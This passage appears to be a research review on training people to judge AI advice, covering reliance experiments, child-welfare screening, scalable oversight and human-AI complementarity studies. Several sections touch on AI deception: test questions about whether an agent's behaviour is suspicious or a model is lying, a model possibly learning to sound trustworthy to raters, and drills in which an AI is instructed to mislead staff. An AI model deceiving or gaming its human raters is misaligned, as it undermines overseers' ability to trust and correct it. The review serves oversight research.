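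Participants had answered a survey beforehand about their knowledge of home energy (for example, whether they were responsible for the utility bills) and their AI literacy (how much they used tools like ChatGPT and how expert they felt). The researchers split them at the median on each score into four groups. They then compared each person's answers with a list of five appliances and seven strategies that the researchers had made.

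| Knowledge of home energy | AI literacy | People | Listed appliances named | Listed strategies matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 28 | 69% | 59% |
| Low | High | 24 | 77% | 62% |
| High | Low | 12 | 63% | 52% |
| High | High | 21 | 76% | 57% |

People with high AI literacy named about 9 percentage points more of the appliances, or roughly half an appliance out of five. One passage in the paper reports the opposite, but the group averages and the conclusion both support this result. Knowledge of home energy made almost no difference.

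Jung and colleagues conclude that AI literacy distinguished the groups with better results, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared the four groups on 20 measures, and only the share of appliances named differed significantly ($p = 0.037$). With 20 unrelated measures, chance alone would produce one such result on average. The direct comparison between high and low AI literacy is stronger ($p = 0.009$), but it concerns the same measure, which stands out partly because so many were compared. The groups also didn't differ in how long they talked to the chatbot, how much they wrote or how often they evaluated its suggestions, so it is unclear how AI literacy would have helped.

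Participants had little chance to benefit from knowing about home energy. They could not see the readings, so even an expert could not check the chatbot's calculations. Paying energy bills also teaches people little about how much power a pool pump uses. The list of right answers was debatable too. The researchers rated the washing machine's potential for savings as moderate and the dishwasher's as low or moderate, yet they listed the dishwasher and not the washing machine, so a knowledgeable participant who chose the washing machine would have lost a point.

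The researchers suggest that chatbots may equalise performance across levels of expertise. However, they had no group that worked without the chatbot, so they could not tell whether people with more knowledge would have done better on their own.

Three of the conversations show how the two kinds of knowledge might work together. One participant, with high AI literacy but little knowledge of home energy, kept asking for more detail but never questioned the chatbot's suggestions, and matched only 20% of the researchers' solutions. Another, with high scores on both, rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as impractical, proposed ceiling fans, and asked how running the pool pump for less time would affect the water. The chatbot revised its advice, and this participant matched all of the solutions. A third, with low scores on both, barely engaged with the chatbot and still matched 80%. Jung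 and colleagues picked these cases for their contrasts, and the first participant came from the group with the best average.

The group averages are only weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge reinforce each other. High AI literacy was associated with a gain of 13 points among people who knew more about home energy and 8 points among those who knew less. With groups of 12 to 28 people, that 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

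### More trust but no more reliance

Participants who knew more about home energy also thought more highly of the chatbot. About 82% of them agreed it could give expert-level support, compared with 73% of the others. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for trust and also measured reliance.

In their experiment, 298 people completed an online task in which they acted as staff in a university's student support office. They saw the grades and background of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome and was right for 11 of the 15 students. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction at once (the concurrent design) or to answer before seeing it (the sequential design). Half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts about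 the student that best supported the prediction.

At the end, people filled in a trust questionnaire, rated whether they had the knowledge the task required, and said whether they had used AI before.

| | Trust | Agreement with the AI | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledge of the task | higher | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Prior experience with AI | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
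| Seeing an explanation | higher if people answered first, slightly lower if not | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Answering before seeing the advice | higher with an explanation, about the same without | perhaps slightly higher ($p = 0.06$) | higher |

People who thought they knew the task trusted the AI more but did not follow it more. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the students' records easier to judge trusted the AI because it confirmed their own reasoning. This would also explain why they trusted it more when they answered before seeing its prediction, since they could then see that it matched their answer. People who rated their knowledge low trusted the AI more when they saw its prediction straight away.

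But people rated their knowledge after doing the task. Frequent agreement with the AI may have made them both feel more knowledgeable and trust it more. Only 29 people clearly said they lacked the knowledge, so the experiment also can't show much about real novices. Among the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, more years of practice went with less trust and less reliance, so the link between task knowledge and trust does not have a consistent direction.

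The result for AI experience is weak evidence about tool training, because using a chatbot to write emails does not teach a person how often this AI mistakes a future graduate for a dropout. All participants used the AI for the first time in the experiment, and they received no feedback after each prediction on whether it was right.

Participants were not good at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones either. On average, they agreed with 73% of its predictions and were right 73% of the time, which means they agreed with about 82% of its right predictions and 51% of its wrong ones. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were initially right about 67% of the time. If everyone had been that accurate and ignored the AI, they would have agreed with about 67% of its right predictions and 33% of its wrong ones. The advice therefore increased agreement with wrong predictions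 about as much as with right ones, and accuracy rose only because the AI was right more often than the participants were.

The timing of the advice had the clearest effect on reliance. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong one. This is surprising because in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people overrelied less when they had to answer first, and in another, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less. Spillner and colleagues think that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the suggestion. The AI was wrong about only four students, and everyone saw the same four, so the result may depend on those records.

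If this finding holds more widely, it matters for most of the research on appropriate reliance. RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the advice, so measuring them could change how much wrong advice people accept. A training experiment could still compare its groups fairly if every group answered first.

### Critical use in child-welfare screening

In the student experiment, the researchers knew who had graduated, but other decisions have no such answer. When someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a worker has to decide whether to send an investigator. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that has helped with these decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since 2016. The tool estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. According to *AI Mismatches*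 (2025), it uses this as a proxy for long-term maltreatment.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the model bases its estimate on administrative data, such as records of earlier contact with child welfare services, while the worker also knows what the caller said.

Suppose a teacher calls about a boy who used to come to school hungry. His family's records show years of trouble, so the score is high. But the teacher also mentions that the boy's aunt moved in last month and that he has eaten well since. The worker decides not to investigate, and the boy never enters foster care. This doesn't show that the high score was wrong, because he may still be suffering at home without anyone noticing. The worker's decision also affected the outcome, since a child is much less likely to enter care if nobody investigates. Nobody can be certain whether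 she rejected good or bad advice, so nobody can calculate her RAIR or RSR.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose a different standard for such cases. They define critical use as a person's ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that she has and the AI doesn't. Critical use concerns how she reaches a decision, so it does not depend on a correct label. By this standard, the worker did well to ask whether the aunt's arrival changed what the score implied, whatever happened to the boy later. She would have done badly to ignore the score out of dislike for computers, even if she had made the same decision.

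To see whether training can teach people when to rely on an AI, Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment in which novices practised child-maltreatment screening with AI predictions. They could work through cases much faster than on a real hotline, and their mistakes put no child at risk. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. They referred to the written accounts of the cases, which the AI did not have, when explaining their decisions, and used these accounts to learn when to rely on it.

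This kind of practice teaches both task knowledge and tool knowledge. A novice practises the task when she reads about a hungry boy and decides how serious the danger is. When she then sees a high score and realises that it can't reflect the aunt's arrival, she also learns what sort of fact the tool's score leaves out, and she can apply this to later cases.

But because the practice combined the two, the experiment can't show which lesson changed the novices' decisions. It also doesn't show that the decisions got better. Experienced workers may disagree with an AI for good or bad reasons, and *Sibyl* (2021) gives an example of bad ones. Its researchers watched teams of social workers review real referrals with a risk score from 1 to 20. The social workers had task knowledge from extensive training in screening, but they lacked tool knowledge. They weren't sure what the score meant and tended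 to ignore it when it conflicted with their intuition. One team said they didn't understand the score well enough to use it properly. A novice who learned to disagree with the score in the same way would resemble an expert without using the tool critically.

The novices' explanations are therefore important because they suggest that the novices had relevant reasons for disagreeing. But people can also give good reasons for a decision they made by instinct. A stricter test would give two groups the same case and score, but mention the aunt to only one group. People who use the tool critically should depart from the score more often when they know about her.

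It is also unclear how far the result would apply to a real hotline. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, write that evidence on how such models affect real decisions is still limited. They examine a county where a technical constraint made access to the model vary. Their study can show what the model changes, but not what training people to use it would add.

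### The missing comparison

None of the studies reviewed here assigned task training and tool training separately and in combination. That would take four randomly assigned groups: one trained on the task, one on the tool, one on both and one on neither.

The lung cancer experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to testing task training and tool training together, because it had four groups. But the groups differed in when students had the software, either in the workshop or in practice, and all the students learned to read scans. They expected the two uses of the software to reinforce each other, because a student who starts with a better understanding of the task can judge each prediction better. The same argument would apply to task training and tool training, but the experiment did not test it.

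An invented example shows why combining task and tool knowledge could matter. Suppose the software is right on 12 of 20 scans with a shadow behind the heart and on 68 of 80 others. A trainee accepts the software's answer on every scan unless someone tells her about the shadows. If she is told, she decides those 20 scans herself. Without a course in scan reading she can only guess, so she gets 10 of them right, fewer than the software's 12. After the course she gets 16 right.

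| Right answers out of 100 | No tool training | Tool training |
|---|---|---|
| No task training | 80 | 78 |
| Task training | 80 | 84 |

Separate studies of the two courses would conclude that task training is useless and tool training slightly harmful. Together, they raise her accuracy by 4 points. The extra effect of combining them, called the interaction, is

$$(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{tool}}) - (T_{\text{task}} - T_{\text{neither}}) = (84 - 78) - (80 - 80) = 6$$

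where each $T$ is the accuracy of one group with advice.

The interaction could also be negative. Suppose the trainee could already get 14 of the 20 scans right without the course, so the lesson about the tool would by itself bring her to 82. If she looked at each scan before she saw the mark, a course in scan reading might be enough for her to overrule the software on the area behind the heart, even if nobody had told her it fails there. Task training alone would then bring her to 84, and the lesson about the tool would add nothing. The interaction would be (84 − 82) − (84 − 80), or −2.

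The existing studies don't show which is more common, so a hospital with one hour for training doesn't know whether to teach scans, the software or both. The gains from mixed practice are also hard to apply because their cause is unclear. If the novice screeners improved mainly because they learned what the score leaves out, an agency could perhaps teach that in ten minutes. If they improved because they got better at judging danger to a child, the agency would need to give its trainees many more cases.

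The missing experiment would have to be fairly large. With four equal groups, the estimate of the interaction between the two courses has twice the standard error of the estimate of either course's average effect, so it takes four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. The groups would also need equal teaching time. If one group got an hour on scans, another an hour on the software and a third both hours, the third might do best just because it had more training. A fairer version would give the third group half an hour of each, and the group with neither course an hour on something unrelated.

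## Training people to check AI systems that outperform them

In the examples so far, a course in scan reading could make the trainee nearly as accurate as the software, or more accurate on some scans. No course will do this if an AI is much better at the task than any teacher, and the trainee will have to judge answers she could not have produced. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run.

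Poor checking is a particular concern for AI developers because they use people's ratings of AI answers to train their models. If raters prefer answers that only look right, training will produce more of them. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as having two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production.

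### What a course could still add

A course lasts hours or weeks and mostly teaches published knowledge that a strong AI already has. People may therefore still perform far worse than the AI after training, and their new skill may help mainly on cases the AI already gets right.

Suppose the software reads 95 of 100 scans correctly and a trainee reads 60 correctly, including one of the five that the software gets wrong. Together they could get at most 96 right, by always choosing the correct answer when either of them has it. If a general course raises the trainee's score to 70, but the ten extra scans are all ones the software reads correctly, the maximum is still 96. A narrower course that covers only the kind of tumour the software misses might let her get three of the five right instead of one. Her own score would rise only to 62, but the maximum would rise to 98.

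Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where the person is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity", $\Omega$. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, the best accuracy anyone can reach by choosing between the two answers is

$$a + \Omega$$

Task training raises this maximum only if it helps people get cases right that the AI gets wrong. Even then, trainees have to know when to overrule the AI, and by the break-even rule they lose the benefit if they reject more than a little of its correct advice. A useful course might therefore teach them a few specific checks and tell them to defer to the AI on everything else.

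People can sometimes help without knowing the answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) reports that AI agents perform better after training on weak signals of this kind from experts who can't solve the whole task.

### Combining people and AI on 1,886 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much people can add to an AI that mostly outperforms them. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. For the deception questions, people read a record of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The researchers dropped 300 questions that were too easy for the AI and used 952 of the rest for the final test.

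OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of these questions correctly, and the majority answer of three people was correct on 49.9%. The researchers combined the two, mostly with rules that used the people's answer only when the AI was unsure. The best rule got 69.3% right, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, and the figure is slightly overstated because it comes from the best of several rules.

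The 420 participants in this part of the study were lay people from an online pool of workers with experience in evaluating AI models. To prepare, they received written instructions for each kind of question. They could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so their accuracy of 49.9% is probably higher than it would have been without help.

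Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The final test included 122 of these questions.

- In top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.
- In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer the ones on which its confidence was below 80%, and the AI then put everything together into a final answer.

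Top-2 assistance raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17 points on questions the AI got right and 5 points on questions it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. They mostly adopted good suggestions and did not become clearly better at catching bad ones.

Subtask delegation helped with questions that can be easily divided into parts, such as those about long documents. But it failed on all 17 deception questions, including nine that most people answered correctly without help. The AI had created subtasks about the topic of each conversation, such as gardening, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

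### Is human accuracy the main bottleneck?

Xu and colleagues think people's accuracy at the task is a smaller problem than finding the questions that people should decide and helping people catch the AI's mistakes. The table shows how often people and the AI were right on the same questions, in this study and in the larger one by Shi and colleagues. The figures for Xu and colleagues' study are approximate because they combine several published averages.

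| Who was right | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the people | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neither | 22.2% | 22.0% |

In the first study, choosing perfectly between the two answers would have raised the AI's accuracy by 8.9 points, but the best rule raised it by only 0.4. One reason is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, its confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

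But neither the people nor the AI were right on another 22% of questions, and choosing between their answers can't fix those. If a course taught people to answer half of these questions, perfect choices could add about 20 points instead of 9. If the rule still captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain, however, the actual gain would rise only from 0.4 points to 0.9. So the researchers are right that extra skill adds little until someone can tell when to use it, but they can't show that the two abilities are separate. People who know a subject may also have a better sense of when they are right, which would make it easier to choose between their answers and the AI's. Xu and colleagues did not train anyone or compare lay people with experts, and they say that experts could produce very different results.

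Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions about safety, including whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous and whether a model was lying. Their 416 participants also got only descriptions of the tasks and instructions. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, a much smaller gap than in the first study. Choosing between the two answers still gave no gain on average.

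People with AI assistance did worse on questions that the AI got wrong. Those who saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet got 20.6% of these questions right, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher than that of people without help. These differences nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 61.7% with help and 62.5% without it. With a version of subtask delegation that used Google's Gemini, overall accuracy was 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help.

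Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the differences. The assisting models also could not search the internet, even for questions about facts, which made their help worse than it could have been. But in one set of questions about lying models, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and one of its alternatives on the screen was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. They may have found the same wrong answer convincing.

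### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and then revised their answers. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right. Everyone first took a tutorial that typically took 18 minutes and included advice on questioning the model, such as asking about each possible answer separately and comparing the replies.

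Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. People's final answers matched the model's about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong (calculated from the published figures). In 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, people still got the question right. Careful questioning succeeded in 40 of these, about a fifth of the 192: people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Everyone received the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether its advice helped. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

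The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a GPT-4-written list of points to research.

The list did not help. People with it were right on 73% of questions and people without it on 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for right answers. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among people who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

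### What this implies for teaching people the task

Reading about surgery for 20 minutes is a brief form of task training, so this result is a reason for caution about brief training. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, but a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, someone might look up the Lojban word for "cry", see that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, and trust the whole sentence even though its grammar was wrong.

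Someone who knew Lojban would know to check the grammar. The result is therefore less discouraging for a proper course than for quick research, especially if the course teaches which claims an answer depends on. People would also take a course before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't use the lessons to defend it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help for people checking facts. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

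Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as people who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research list, the standard deviation was only 4 points. Luck alone would have produced about 6 if each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right. Seeing the model's answers seems to have pulled people towards the model's score, which helped the weakest and held back the strongest. If so, a course could make someone an excellent researcher but have little effect on her decisions, because she would see the AI's answer first. However, this group had only ten people, and the researchers recruited them separately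 from the main experiment.

Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference to people's confidence in the right answers. This is weak evidence that task knowledge doesn't help, because the analysis pooled all four subjects, and medical experience would help with only one of them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot did worse. This suggests that the successful ones gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Task training would support this strategy, because it helps people answer more questions themselves. But the strategy beats the AI only if people can answer questions that the AI gets wrong,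 and there are fewer of these with newer models. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI already did worse, on average, than the AI alone when the AI alone outperformed people alone.

### Questions about human judges

AISI lists many open questions about people who rate the work of a more expert AI. The experiments above give early answers to some of them.

- Does it help to pool several people's answers? It did for Xu and colleagues, whose participants were right 43.5% of the time individually and 49.9% by majority vote.
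- Does it help to give more weight to confident raters? Possibly, but confidence can mislead. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in wrong answers as they did more research.
- Does more time help? Shi and colleagues found that people often took much longer with assistance without becoming more accurate.
- Does it help to question the model? The people who questioned GPT-3.5 improved a lot but would have done better to accept its answers.
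- Can people tell which of two copies of a model is right if one points out flaws in the other's argument? Recchia and colleagues tried something similar by showing half of the people in their first experiment arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

AISI asks two other questions that are directly about what a course could teach. The first is whether people can learn how long to spend on each decision, since very easy and very hard decisions should both be made quickly. The second is whether AI answers have surface features, such as tone, that non-experts can use to judge when to trust them. Lessons in such features might not work for long, because a model that learns from people's ratings could learn to sound trustworthy.

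AISI also wants research on attention. Someone auditing a long stream of AI output that is almost all fine may stop paying attention and miss the rare failure, even if she knows the task.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations test their staff's attention by secretly putting mistakes into the AI advice they receive. Staff who notice and reject the mistakes pass the drill. These drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their employees.

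An investigator first chooses what kind of mistake to plant, which should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. She can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. In one of the proposal's examples, GPT-4o mini, instructed this way, confidently links a heart sound to the wrong disease. She then decides how realistic the drill can safely be. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but a planted mistake could reach a patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest avoiding emergencies, letting some doctors suspend the drills, and, for work as dangerous as controlling nuclear weapons, running drills only in a separate training environment.

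After the drill, the investigator corrects any harm and explains to staff what happened. People who failed get a warning and, if they keep failing, a course on staying vigilant. If many people fail, the organisation might change how it makes decisions or even stop using the AI.

Besides accidents, Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, or start rejecting good advice. The basic design doesn't guard against the last of these, because someone who rejects everything the AI suggests would get a perfect score on a drill that counts only planted mistakes. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that person would be a much worse colleague than someone who fails an occasional drill. A better drill would also measure how often people reject correct advice.

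The proposal includes no trial, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may want evidence before they pay for drills. In other experiments, researchers have planted errors to see whether people accept them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several, including one in which people solving mazes got wrong predictions with explanations. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. These studies suggest that people would miss many of the errors planted in drills. To show that drills make people better at catching errors, researchers would have to assign drills to a random half of the staff and later compare how both halves handle correct advice and mistakes the AI makes on its own.

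Drills are also limited when the AI outperforms the staff. Hunter and colleagues count people as overreliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so a fair drill must use mistakes people can catch. A radiologist who passes every drill has shown that she is paying attention, but she may still miss an error she lacks the knowledge to recognise.
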